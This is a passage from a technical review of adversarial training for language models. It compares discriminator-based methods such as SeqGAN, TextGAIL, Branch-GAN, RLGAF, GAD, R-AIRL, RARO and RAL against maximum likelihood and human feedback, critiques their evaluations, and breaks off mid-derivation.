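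Higher is better for BLEU and the human rating, and lower is better for the rest. SeqGAN with completions beat maximum likelihood on BLEU, but raters scored it clearly lower. Raters scored the version with one reward per sentence slightly higher than maximum likelihood, but by less than the reported uncertainty of 0.22. That version also had a better forward score and a worse reverse score, as we would expect from simply lowering the temperature of the maximum likelihood model.

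When Semeniuta and colleagues chose settings by embedding distance, the lowest available adversarial learning rate was always the best, which amounts to almost no adversarial training.

Tevet, Habib and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Text GANs as Language Models*, instead measured how well adversarial generators predict real text. Because some of these generators don't output usable probabilities, Tevet and colleagues gave the generator the true text so far, had it produce the next character 2,000 times, and used the frequencies as probabilities. If "e" comes up 500 times, its probability is 0.25. Their measure, bits per character, is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability given to the correct character, so a probability of 0.25 contributes 2 bits.

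On Wikipedia text with 27 different characters, random guessing scores 4.75 bits per character, where lower is better. SeqGAN scored 1.85 after maximum likelihood pretraining and 1.99 after adversarial training. That increase of 0.14 bits makes a 100-character passage about 16,000 times less probable under the model. The best language models of the time scored 1.19, but they had better architectures, so SeqGAN's pretrained version is the fairer comparison.

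A model's prediction score can get worse without its generated text getting worse. Each prediction starts from real text, so the score doesn't reflect exposure bias, the problem that adversarial training was meant to solve. Lowering the temperature, which reduces variety, also worsens the score. If the next word is A 80% of the time and B 20%, a model with exactly those probabilities needs an average of 0.72 bits per word. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model needs 0.89. Tevet and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with adversarial training having mainly reduced variety. They also looked at a few samples and thought adversarial training had made the text slightly worse.

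### TextGAIL

Later systems, including ScratchGAN and ColdGANs, had to be compared against the temperature sweep. In *TextGAIL*, Wu, Li and Yu (2021) suspected that earlier discriminators had been too weak to give a reliable reward, and used pretrained networks for both the generator and the discriminator. The generator was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, and the discriminator was RoBERTa, a text classifier of similar size.

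TextGAIL uses a contrastive discriminator, which compares a generated answer with the reference answer to the same prompt. The discriminator scores both answers and converts the scores into probabilities with the formula that Ziegler and colleagues used to fit a reward model to human choices. Here there are two options instead of four, and training always treats the reference as the preferred answer. The generated answer's probability is the reward. If the generated answer scores 1 and the reference 2, the reward is 0.27. Only the difference between the scores matters, so a generated answer isn't penalised for having an unusual prompt.

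The generator trains with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient that limits how much each update can change the generator. For a text with normalised reward $A$, PPO maximises

$$\min\left(\rho A, \; \mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon) A\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the text's current probability divided by its probability before the update. If $\epsilon = 0.2$ and $A$ is positive, the generator gains nothing by making the text more than 20% more probable. A temporary mistake by the discriminator therefore does limited damage. Wu and colleagues also mixed reference answers into the generator's training examples, starting at 30%, and gave them a fixed reward. This works much like adding maximum likelihood training.

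The TextGAIL paper compares its model with a GPT-2 fine-tuned by maximum likelihood, at temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 for both. TextGAIL had the better curve across these temperatures for image captions, sentences that had to include three given words, and story endings. The two models did not differ significantly on news sentences.

For the human comparison, five crowdworkers judged each of 100 pairs of outputs per task.

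| Task | Preferred TextGAIL | Preferred maximum likelihood | Could not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 31.2% | 27.6% | 41.2% |
| News sentences | 44.2% | 44.2% | 11.6% |
| Sentences from three words | 59.6% | 34.6% | 5.8% |
| Story endings | 60.5% | 23.4% | 16.1% |

Only the differences in the last two rows were statistically significant. In these two tasks the models answer a prompt, so both raters and the discriminator can compare answers directly. For the baseline, Wu and colleagues used nucleus sampling with a temperature of 0.8 because it produced less repetition. That temperature was reasonable, but the human comparison did not include others, and another setting might have narrowed the gap.

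The gains also required PPO and a pretrained, contrastive discriminator. With an ordinary discriminator, BLEU-2 on the three-word task fell from 16.23 to 13.72, which was worse than the 15.74 from maximum likelihood. A contrastive discriminator without pretraining also did worse than maximum likelihood, at 15.14. Without PPO, training diverged.

### Branch-GAN

In *Branch-GAN*, Carlsson, Broberg and colleagues (2024) started from the 410-million and 1-billion-parameter versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained these models on 100,000 passages of 128 tokens each, less than 0.01% of Pythia's original training data. For each passage, the generator writes 16 tokens from each of 32 random starting points, which gives 512 generated tokens to learn from. It also trains by maximum likelihood on the passage itself.

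The discriminator scores every token. It also predicts what the next token would score if it were real and if it were generated. Suppose these predictions are 0.8 and 0.4. Training then raises the probability of a generated token by the full amount if the token scores 0.8 or more, and by a smaller amount if it scores 0.6. It lowers the probability if the token scores below 0.4. In Carlsson and colleagues' early experiments with a plain policy gradient, the generator often collapsed, but they saw no collapses after they switched to this scheme.

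They then collected more than 10,000 judgements from freelancers. Each freelancer read the opening of a Wikipedia article or a story and two possible continuations, then chose the better one or called them equal. There were 100 openings of each kind, and three people judged every pair. On fiction, the freelancers rated the larger Branch-GAN model's continuation at least as good as the human original 76% of the time. The figure was 12% for the original Pythia of the same size, 27% for a Pythia with 6.9 billion parameters, and 39% for Llama 2 with 7 billion.

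Most of Branch-GAN's 76% were ties. It beat the human text in only 18% of judgements, compared with 34% for Llama 2. But when raters compared the two models directly on fiction, they preferred Branch-GAN 57% to 30%. All three raters gave the same answer for only 39% of pairs.

The baselines' sampling settings are a bigger concern. Carlsson and colleagues asked raters to compare three settings for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia and used the best, nucleus sampling with a penalty for repetition. None of the three changed the temperature. All models also used beam search, which keeps the eight most probable partial texts at each step. The resulting Pythia text had a perplexity of about 2 under the same model, while human text had 13. Plain sampling from a good language model should give a perplexity much closer to human text's, so the beam search probably caused the kind of repetition that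 Holtzman and colleagues described. Only 46% of the tokens in a typical Pythia continuation were distinct, compared with 72% in human text.

Branch-GAN still did much better than the Pythia of the same size when both used nucleus sampling, beam search and the penalty (50% against 12% on fiction). Adversarial training therefore made the model much less prone to repetition under these settings. It is less clear whether Branch-GAN would beat a Pythia with well-chosen sampling settings. When Carlsson and colleagues varied the temperature on news text, they found that the original models could match Branch-GAN's best BLEU score with more variety. They blame BLEU for disagreeing with their raters, which is plausible given its record, but acknowledge that some sampling setting might make the original models better than Branch-GAN.

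### Choosing measures for current models

*Neural Language Generation* (Gârbacea and Mei, 2020) still found no standard way to assess generated text. The oracle score is now useful mainly for checking new training code, and only alongside a measure of variety. BLEU is reasonable for tasks such as translation, where a reference leaves little freedom. Carlsson and colleagues know of no study in which BLEU tracks human judgement of open-ended writing.

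Perplexity on real text can show that further training has reduced the variety of a model's output, but it doesn't rank outputs by quality. Loss under the 1-billion-parameter Pythia was lower for texts that all three raters disliked (2.06) than for texts they all liked (2.86), probably because repetition is easy to predict.

Self-BLEU measures variety by checking for repeated wording. It takes little compute, but it can miss a generator that keeps rephrasing one topic, like the one that wrote about microplastics in oysters. Embedding distance is better suited to detecting that kind of repetition. It is also easy to update, because the formula works with any network that turns text into vectors. *Distribution Aware Metrics for Conditional Natural Language Generation* (2022), for example, uses a newer sentence encoder. The compared texts need similar lengths, because the distance is sensitive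 to length. The reverse score also detects lost variety, but it requires training another language model for every generator tested.

A fresh discriminator can compare finished models as well as help diagnose problems during training. Wu and colleagues trained one that was right 94% of the time for maximum likelihood and 77% for TextGAIL. But it was another RoBERTa, the kind of network TextGAIL was trained to fool, so a different architecture would have given a fairer test.

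The most convincing way to show that adversarial training improves a current model would still be to have people compare answers from the model with and without it on the same prompts. The experimenters should search equally hard for good sampling settings for both models, using prompts not used in the comparison, and should also measure variety over many answers.

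## Whether text that fools a discriminator is text people prefer

Human comparisons measure which of two texts people think is better, while a discriminator learns how typical a text is of the references. The two agree when the generator makes mistakes that the references don't, such as broken grammar or endless repetition, but disagree when the typical reference is not very good.

### Typical answers and better answers

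Suppose 70% of the reference answers to a question are mediocre and 30% are excellent. Adversarial training ideally ends when the generator's distribution matches that of the references, so the generator would write a mediocre answer 70% of the time. The discriminator would then score both kinds of answer 0.5, and the reward would not push the generator toward the excellent ones.

Adversarial training would make a better generator worse. If the generator writes excellent answers half the time, the best discriminator scores a mediocre answer at $0.7/(0.7 + 0.5) = 0.58$ and an excellent one at $0.3/(0.3 + 0.5) = 0.38$. Excellent answers score lower because they make up half of the generator's output but only 30% of the references.

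Training on human preferences has no such stopping point. If raters choose the excellent answer over the mediocre one 90% of the time, a reward model that fits these choices scores the excellent answer higher by $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Under the usual drift penalty with weight $\beta$, training ideally multiplies the starting model's odds of writing an excellent answer by 9 when $\beta = 1$ and by 81 when $\beta = 0.5$. The table shows how often each method's ideal generator would write an excellent answer.

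| Starting model | Adversarial training | Preferences, $\beta = 1$ | Preferences, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| 30% | 30% | 79% | 97% |
| 50% | 30% | 90% | 99% |

A discriminator can compare answers in pairs without learning which one people prefer. TextGAIL's contrastive discriminator compares two answers, as a rater would, but it is trained to always pick the reference, even if the generated answer is better.

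Zhang and colleagues recognise this problem in RLGAF, their adversarial alternative to human feedback. The generator can already write some good answers, but the discriminator still learns to label them as generated. If it can't identify them by their quality, it may learn some irrelevant difference instead, which then affects the reward. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the discriminator far fewer examples and training steps than the generator. They report that this usually worked as long as the generator didn't collapse.

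### What the references have to show

One remedy is for someone to pick out the mediocre references and remove them. Finding 300 excellent answers in the example would mean reading about 1,000, which takes a little over eight hours at 30 seconds each. That is much less work than making tens of thousands of comparisons, but the person makes these choices before training and can't react to new faults in the generator's output.

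The references also determine how harmless the generator's answers are. If 5% of the reference answers to dangerous requests give harmful instructions, a perfect adversarial generator also gives them 5% of the time. If the references include no dangerous requests, the discriminator gets no examples of good refusals, and its scores for answers to such requests depend on how it happens to generalise. Human raters can compare two answers to any prompt, including one without a reference answer.

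Accuracy is even harder to reward, because a sentence with the wrong date can read as well as one with the right date, and an abstract with invented findings can read like a real one. The discriminator rewards accuracy only if the reference texts are accurate and the discriminator can recognise the generator's errors.

In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on a dataset of questions with short answers. The generator learned to write shorter answers but not to choose the right words, and its text made less sense than the original model's. When asked for the net worth of the richest person on earth, the generator answered "$1.5 trillion" twice.

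Zhang and colleagues also hoped that RLGAF would reduce invented answers. They argue that supervised fine-tuning on an expert's "not sure" can teach a model to hedge even when it knows the answer, and that an adversarial generator avoids this because it never sees the expert's text. But the discriminator does see that text, and would learn to score hedged answers to such questions higher. They did not test whether RLGAF reduced invented answers.

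The discriminator's reward does not easily explain another of their results. They asked a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews to write positive ones, and eight of ten samples were positive. The references included both positive and negative reviews, so typical text could be either. But a model that wrote positive reviews half the time would still produce eight or more out of ten in about 5% of such tests.

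Human preferences are not a reliable guide to quality either. Ziegler and colleagues' raters, for example, usually preferred copied summaries that the researchers thought were worse. More careful raters could correct that mistake, but a better discriminator would only push the generator to match the references more closely.

### Replies that people preferred

Training a generator to produce typical human text is useful when its output is clearly worse than ordinary human text. Chatbots of the mid-2010s, for example, gave too many dull replies. If 2% of human replies are "I don't know" but the generator gives that reply 20% of the time, the best discriminator scores it at $0.02/0.22 = 0.09$. This low score trains the generator to use it less often.

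Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, used a discriminator in place of the human judge in a Turing test, who tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They trained a recurrent network on film subtitles to write replies. The discriminator was given the two previous lines and the reply, and the reward was its estimate of the probability that a person had written the reply. The better of their two versions estimated a separate reward for each word, as SeqGAN does.

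After each adversarial update, the generator also trained on human replies by maximum likelihood. Without this step, the discriminator became too much better than the generator, and the generator's perplexity rose sharply within hours.

Li and colleagues asked three crowdworkers to choose the better of two outputs for 200 items. One output came from the adversarial model, and the other from a system that generated many candidate replies and used mutual information to choose among them, which favours replies specific to the message. The crowdworkers preferred the adversarial model's single replies 62% to 18%, with 20% ties, and its simulated three-turn conversations 72% to 10%, with 18% ties.

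These are large margins, and the crowdworkers were judging quality rather than guessing which reply was human. But the test compared two different systems, not the same system with and without adversarial training, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the discriminator. The same method brought no clear improvement in machine translation. Li and colleagues suggest that it helps most when many outputs are acceptable and the generator's text differs greatly from the references, which fits the problem of dull replies.

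They also trained a separate evaluator to tell human replies from generated ones. Their main measure was the evaluator's error rate, which would be 50% if the two were indistinguishable. As a check, they measured how accurately a classifier could tell the generated replies from random human replies. Low accuracy suggests that the generated replies have little to do with the message.

| Source of replies | Evaluator wrong | Accuracy against random replies |
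|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, most probable words | 4.9% | 94.5% |
| Maximum likelihood, ordinary sampling | 37.2% | 67.9% |
| Mutual information (version with the higher accuracy) | 7.3% | 95.3% |
| Adversarial, reward for each word | 9.8% | 95.2% |

Ordinary sampling fooled the evaluator almost four times as often as the adversarial model did, although its replies were sometimes incoherent, such as "objects pick objects up objects objects objects objects". Crowdworkers liked the adversarial model's replies, but the evaluator easily recognised them as machine-written. The crowdworkers didn't rate the ordinary samples, but it is hard to believe they would have preferred them.

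The evaluator was also unreliable. Li and colleagues gave it four tests with known correct results, such as telling human replies from other human replies, where it should be right half the time. On average it was off by 19 percentage points, while the systems other than ordinary sampling differed by only about six. The adversarial model's small advantage under this evaluator therefore means little, and the human ratings are much better evidence.

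### Reviews that fooled people

Gârbacea, Carton and colleagues (2019), in *Judge the Judges*, tested on a larger scale whether discriminators and people agree. They used 12 generators to write Amazon reviews of books, electronics and films. The generators included SeqGAN, RankGAN, LeakGAN and maximum likelihood models at several temperatures. They trained seven discriminators on real reviews mixed with reviews from all the generators.

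The human test used 150 reviews from each generator and 1,800 real ones. Each of 900 crowdworkers labelled 20 reviews as real or fake, so every review received five labels. Individual labels were right 67% of the time, and the majority label was right 73% of the time. People usually recognised real reviews, but individual labels for generated reviews were right only 54% of the time. The best discriminator was right 78% of the time overall.

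Gârbacea and colleagues ranked 12 generators by how often their reviews fooled people and, separately, by how often they fooled each discriminator. The human and discriminator rankings were nearly opposite. The discriminator that disagreed most with the individual human labels reversed the human order for 54 of the 66 possible pairs of generators. None of the seven discriminators agreed with people more often than it disagreed, but BLEU ordered 58 of the pairs the same way people did.

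The main reason appears to be variety. The table gives the accuracy of one discriminator, a recurrent network, on six of the generators, along with their Self-BLEU scores, where higher means less variety.

| Generator | Discriminator's accuracy | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 1.0 | 48% | 19 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.7 | 93% | 48 |
| Maximum likelihood, temperature 0.5 | 99% | 70 |
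| SeqGAN | 50% | 14 |
| LeakGAN | 87% | 18 |
| Gated Contexts to Sequences | 98% | 73 |

Gated Contexts to Sequences, a model that writes reviews from product information, fooled people most often, but the discriminator recognised nearly all of its reviews. They were bland and grammatical, with sentences such as "this book is awesome". One such review is believable on its own, but a discriminator trained on thousands of them can learn the phrases the model repeats, while a crowdworker who sees 20 reviews from various sources cannot. SeqGAN's reviews varied more but contained errors that people noticed, such as "it was slow he kept me interested". Ranking the generators by repetitiveness alone put 62 of the 66 pairs in the same order as people did.

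Both judgements are reasonable, since a website with thousands of nearly identical reviews would look suspicious even if each one were convincing on its own. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that discriminators may be more useful for judging a whole account or chatbot than a single text. They doubt that fooling a discriminator is the right objective for writing single texts that people take for real.

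People in the study judged which reviews were real, not which were better, so it doesn't measure preference directly. The result still counts against using a discriminator in place of a rater, because the discriminators disagreed with people even about how realistic the generators' text was. The crowdworkers' comments suggest that judgements of realism and quality overlap. They labelled reviews as fake because of bad grammar, odd word choices, contradictions or repetition, but also because a review was too formal, vague or unemotional.

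Gârbacea and colleagues suspected that bots had written some of the real reviews, which would have misled the discriminators. They therefore rescored the same discriminators, treating the majority human label as correct instead of the true source. The rankings then agreed with people more often than not, though still less than BLEU did. However, the scoring itself produces part of this agreement. If a discriminator labels all of a generator's reviews as fake and people judge 60% of them real, the discriminator's accuracy on that generator falls to 40%, which makes the generator look good. Choosing references carefully is sensible, but training new discriminators on cleaner references would be a better test.

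### RLGAF against human feedback

Zhang and colleagues compared adversarial training directly with human feedback. They used two versions of Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters, the original and one that others had already trained further on the GPT4All data. They trained each version in three ways:

- Supervised fine-tuning used 9,314 reference answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, for 3 or 10 epochs.
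- Human feedback used 864 or 1,632 prompts and a ready-made Open Assistant reward model of the same size as the generator.
- RLGAF used 150 or 570 reference answers to train the discriminator.

Answers were limited to 70 tokens. Three people rated each model's answers to 30 prompts as good (1), average (0) or bad (−1). The prompts covered factual questions, common sense, creative tasks and dialogue. A trained model's score was its total rating minus the untrained model's, so it could range from −60 to 60. GPT-4 used the same scale to rate answers to these 30 prompts and to 200 new ones, for which scores could range from −400 to 400.

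| Training | People, original Pythia | People, GPT4All version | GPT-4, original Pythia | GPT-4, GPT4All version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 3 epochs | −21 | −2 | −10 | −3 |
| Fine-tuning, 10 epochs | −14 | −9 | −12 | −8 |
| Human feedback, 864 prompts | −2 | 1 | −12 | −5 |
| Human feedback, 1,632 prompts | −5 | −3 | −40 | −8 |
| RLGAF, 150 references | 4 | −1 | −9 | 4 |
| RLGAF, 570 references | 2 | 5 | 3 | 11 |

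The GPT-4 columns cover the 200 new prompts. RLGAF has the highest score in every column, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that it can compete with the other methods while using fewer samples. But the gains are tiny. A score of 5 over 30 prompts could mean that two answers went from bad to good, one went from bad to average, and the rest stayed the same.

The human ratings don't show whether RLGAF or human feedback works better. Over 30 prompts, the best RLGAF model's total score was 6 points higher than the best human-feedback model's on the original Pythia and 4 points higher on the GPT4All version. If two equally good models differ by about one point on a typical prompt, the difference between their totals has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{30} \approx 5.5$ points by chance alone. Gârbacea and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 111 reviews per generator to show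 that generated reviews were comparable to human ones.

GPT-4's ratings are inconclusive. On the original 30 prompts, GPT-4 gave the RLGAF version of the original Pythia with 150 references a score of −15, while people gave it 4, their highest score for any version of that model. RLGAF leads on the larger set of 200 new prompts, but mostly because the other methods made the models worse.

The human-feedback runs seem to have been poor. Their reward hardly rose during training, and Zhang and colleagues could try only a few learning rates. With 570 prompts, human feedback scored −48 against the original Pythia in GPT-4's ratings of responses to the new prompts. With 150 prompts it scored −2, better than RLGAF's −9 with 150 references. A method that makes a model much worse with more training probably needs different settings. A fairer test would also refit the reward model as the generator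 changes.

RLGAF's smaller sample size is also misleading, because it counts only the references shown to the discriminator. In each epoch, RLGAF used 10 references and trained the generator on 100 samples, while human feedback used 32 samples. If these numbers held throughout, the RLGAF run with 570 references trained its generator on about 5,700 samples, compared with 1,632 in the longer human-feedback run. At the reported speeds, the RLGAF run would have taken about 23 hours and the human-feedback run three and a half.

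The rating scale favours adversarial training too. An answer could count as good even if it was factually wrong, as long as it was coherent and not too repetitive. One answer given as an example of a good one never mentions attention, although the question was about the attention mechanism in transformers, the networks behind most language models. The test mostly measured whether a model sounded like an assistant, which a discriminator can easily teach.

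The experiment shows that a 1.4-billion-parameter model can answer about as coherently after adversarial training on a few hundred references as it did before. It is much weaker evidence that the method could replace human feedback. To test that, we would want hundreds of prompts, a well-tuned reward model and separate ratings for accuracy.

### Whether prediction is the harder task

A different objection to discriminators is that fooling one is too easy. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting a particular text generally takes more intelligence than writing a realistic one. He mainly wanted to show that next-word training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level, but he adds that "GPTs are being trained to a much harder task than GANs" (generative adversarial networks).

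The clearest example uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose a web page lists codes, each followed by the text that produced it. To predict the text, a model has to reverse the code. A generator only has to make up a text, compute its code and write the code before the text. Even a discriminator that can check codes would detect no errors. If each text is eight random letters, a model predicting it has to find the right one among 209 billion possibilities, while a generator can use any of them.

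A generator has this advantage only if it can choose the text before it writes the code. To do that, it needs another source of randomness, such as the noise that image generators start from, or the ability to do hidden work before it answers. Most text generators write from left to right, and their only randomness comes from picking each word, so once they have written a code, they must find a text that matches it, just as a predictor must. Such a generator could memorise a few pairs, but it would then write them far too often, and a good discriminator would give them low scores.

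The advantage also disappears if the prompt contains the code. The AI researcher Paul Christiano notes in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that completing a given text so that it looks human is even harder than predicting the next word. RLGAF and the chatbot by Li and colleagues both work from a prompt. In theory, adversarial and maximum likelihood training have the same ideal end point, so Yudkowsky's comparison applies mainly to generators that can choose what to write about, or to discriminators too weak to notice mistakes.

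Christiano also doubts that we can infer much about real models from how hard a task is to do perfectly. If a rock paper scissors player could see their opponent's move in advance, but only in encrypted form, perfect play would require breaking the encryption. Yet a player who wins a third of the time has learned nothing difficult. Jan Kulveit, another commenter, makes a similar point about limited resources. Some people try to predict lottery numbers, but that isn't evidence of what they can learn.

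Yudkowsky's argument is more convincing about what each word of training can teach. Predicting the results section of a scientific paper rewards any knowledge that makes the actual results less surprising. A weak discriminator may accept any plausible results, so it teaches the generator little about which ones are true. This is a good reason to train on prediction first and use a discriminator afterwards, as TextGAIL, Branch-GAN and RLGAF do. But training on prediction doesn't optimize for what people prefer either. A perfect predictor trained on the references in the first example would also write mediocre answers 70% of the time.

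## Training on reference answers without ratings or a correctness check

For some tasks, good answers are easy to collect, but new answers are hard to grade. A research funder has thousands of abstracts from grants it paid for, and a question-and-answer website has thousands of answers that readers upvoted. No program can check whether a new abstract or answer is good, and asking experts to compare outputs is expensive.

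The simplest way to use such a collection is supervised fine-tuning, but this is awkward for current models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The references usually contain only the answers. If $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning and $y$ the answer, the model gives that answer with probability

$$q(y \mid x) = \sum_z q(z, y \mid x)$$

and the sum covers every line of reasoning the model might have written. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, note that computing this sum is impractical, so maximum likelihood training can't raise it directly. Fine-tuning on the answers alone teaches the model to answer without reasoning. A discriminator can score just the finished answer, and the policy gradient then makes the reasoning behind high-scoring answers more likely.

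Four recent methods train language models against a discriminator without human ratings, but they differ in their reference data and discriminators. Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), from Ye, Dong and colleagues' *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025), uses a stronger model's answers as references. R-AIRL, from *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, needs the experts' reasoning as well as their answers. In RARO, from Cai and colleagues, a single model both writes answers and compares them with the references. Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), from Bou and colleagues, uses a separate discriminator that is given only final answers.

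| Method | References | Discriminator | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | A stronger model's answers | Separate, same size as the generator by default | Score for the whole answer |
| R-AIRL | Expert answers with reasoning | Separate, same size as the generator | Average score over the reasoning and answer |
| RARO | Expert answers | The generator itself, in a second role | Verdict of a comparison with the expert answer |
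| RAL | Final answers | Separate, any size | Probability that the answer is a reference |

### Copying a stronger model

Companies that sell access to a language model often provide its text but not its token probabilities. To copy such a model, people normally fine-tune a smaller one, the student, on its answers. Ye and colleagues collected the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat to 200,000 chat prompts and used them as references for students with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

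The discriminator starts as a copy of the student, with a new final layer that returns a single number. If $y^*$ is GPT-5-Chat's answer and $y$ the student's, the discriminator trains to minimise

$$-\log \sigma(D(x, y^*) - D(x, y))$$

This is the formula for fitting a reward model to human choices between two answers, except that GPT-5-Chat's answer is always treated as the preferred one, as the reference was in TextGAIL. The student's reward is $D(x, y)$. With the more common loss, which classifies each answer as real or generated, the smallest Qwen student scored 47.9 instead of 48.9 when GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, evaluated it.

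GPT-4o scored the students' answers against its own. The largest student scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD, while GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. Human raters preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in almost every comparison and preferred the alternative less than 30% of the time.

Some of the gain may come from longer answers. After GAD, the largest student's answers on the main test averaged 439 tokens, compared with 322 before training and 329 for GPT-5-Chat. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, which favours longer answers. The extra length is also odd because GAD is supposed to make the student resemble GPT-5-Chat.

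GAD needs a warm-up, in which the student trains on the references by maximum likelihood for one pass while the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the references. *SODA* (2026), a later paper on copying models from their text, also calls this stage a requirement. A student with 7 billion parameters scored 50.8 with the full warm-up, 49.7 without the student's part and 49.0 without the discriminator's part. The last score is slightly below the 49.2 from ordinary fine-tuning.

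GAD still needs someone to decide what a good answer is. OpenAI did this when it trained GPT-5-Chat, and the student inherits the results, including any mistakes that the discriminator can't distinguish from good answers.

### Learning from expert reasoning

R-AIRL trains its discriminator on the whole text, including the reasoning. A discriminator trained only to separate expert text from generated text could do so by writing style, so R-AIRL changes the labels. It labels generated reasoning as good if the reasoning ends in the same answer as the expert's, and as bad otherwise. It labels expert reasoning as good, but also makes damaged copies, for example by changing a number or an arithmetic sign, and labels those as bad.

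On GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems, a model with 3 billion parameters got 31% right when the labels ignored the final answer and 56% when they used it. The reward's correlation with correctness also rose, from 0.18 to 0.47. Adding damaged copies raised the correlation to 0.54, but accuracy hardly changed.

But for problems like these, comparing the final answer with the expert's is already a correctness check. The same paper tested a reward that used only this check, and it beat R-AIRL in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. On GSM8K, for example, Qwen2.5-7B got 89.0% right with the check, 85.8% with R-AIRL, and 70.1% after supervised fine-tuning. R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations, but only if we choose the best of its three versions each time.

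R-AIRL's discriminator can also score answers to new questions without being given the right answer, which a correctness check needs. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers beat choosing one at random in 26 of 27 tests. The discriminator could also find the approximate location of an error inserted into correct reasoning, with up to 86% accuracy. So R-AIRL is more useful for checking reasoning than for replacing a correctness check during training.

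### One model that writes and compares

RARO uses neither the expert reasoning nor the answer matching. One model acts as both generator and discriminator. As the generator, it answers a question. As the discriminator, it receives its own answer and the expert's, unlabeled, reasons about them, and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The discriminator gets a reward of 1 for picking the expert's answer, and the generator gets 1 when the discriminator picks the generator's answer instead. A tie gives both roles a smaller reward.

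In one setting, the discriminator received a reward of 0.55 for declaring a tie. It receives 1 for a correct choice between the two answers and 0 for an incorrect one, so it does better by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. Without this option, it has to guess when the answers are equally good, which makes the generator's reward random.

Cai and colleagues derive this kind of training from maximum likelihood. Under the usual drift penalty, the ideal generator for a reward $r$ is

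$$q_r(y \mid x) = \frac{q_0(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $q_0$ is the starting model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The next step is to find the reward that makes the reference answer $y^*$ most probable under this generator. Taking the logarithm and differentiating with respect to the reward's parameters gives

$$\nabla \log q_r(y^* \mid x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\nabla r(x, y^*) - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q_r}[\nabla r(x, y)]\right)$$

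The reward should therefore rise for reference answers and fall for the generator's own answers, which is how a discriminator trains. The formula needs only samples of the generator's answers, so it avoids the impractical sum over lines of reasoning. But the derivation assumes that the generator fully adapts to each new reward, while RARO alternates small updates to the generator and discriminator. The derivation also covers only a discriminator that scores one answer at a time, not one that compares two.

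The table gives accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines four numbers to make 24, and on DeepMath, a collection of harder maths problems. The poetry column gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to an expert's.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
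| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Correctness check | 57.7% | 66.2% | none available |

On Countdown, where answers are easy to check, RARO came close to the performance of training with a correctness check. On DeepMath, where judging an answer can be as hard as solving the problem, it closed about 60% of the gap between the untrained model and the one trained with a check. RARO clearly beat fine-tuning on both tasks, which is good evidence that training against a discriminator can improve more than style. The poetry result depends on GPT-5's preferences, and GPT-5 still chose the expert's poem most of the time.

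To see which parts of RARO mattered, Cai and colleagues removed them one at a time when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which scored 41.3% on DeepMath with the full method. Accuracy fell to 35.4% without replay of old answers, 35.9% when the discriminator didn't reason first, and 36.9% when it judged each answer on its own. Using separate models for the generator and discriminator gave 39.4%, a difference within the margin of error, so sharing one model mainly saves memory.

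### How RAL works

RAL keeps the two models separate, so the discriminator can be much larger than the generator. Both come from Qwen3, a family of open models. In each training step:

1. The generator writes 8 or 16 responses to each prompt, depending on the task. Each response contains reasoning and a final answer.
2. The program extracts the final answer. A response in the wrong format gets a reward of 0, and the discriminator never sees it.
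3. The discriminator reads the prompt and the final answer, but not the reasoning. It replies with one token, A for a reference or B for a generated answer. The reward is the probability it gives to A.
4. GRPO compares the rewards within each group and updates the generator, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.
5. The discriminator trains to classify the new answers and the references for the same prompts. If its recent accuracy is above a threshold, the program skips this update.

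Every token in a response shares its advantage, including the reasoning that the discriminator never read.

The accuracy threshold was 90% for multiplication and 75% for the other tasks. The program could skip at most 20 discriminator updates in a row for multiplication and 50 for the other tasks, to keep the discriminator from going too far out of date.

Bou and colleagues added two more safeguards in their last experiment, on grant abstracts. One was replay, in which a third of the discriminator's training examples came from earlier generator output and the matching references. The other was weight averaging. The program keeps one copy of the discriminator for training, with parameters $\phi$, and another for scoring, with parameters $\bar{\phi}$. After each update, it moves the scoring copy slightly towards the training copy:

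$$\bar{\phi} \leftarrow 0.995 \bar{\phi} + 0.005 \phi$$

If the training copy suddenly changed and then stayed the same, the scoring copy would need about 138 updates to move halfway to it. This lag protects the generator from sudden changes in the reward, but also gives it more time to exploit a weakness that the training copy has already corrected.

### How a discriminator can teach arithmetic

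A multiplication question has only one right answer, and the references always contain it. Suppose the generator gets a question right with probability $a$. From the formula for a perfect discriminator, $p/(p+q)$, the right answer scores

$$D^*(x, y^*) = \frac{1}{1 + a}$$

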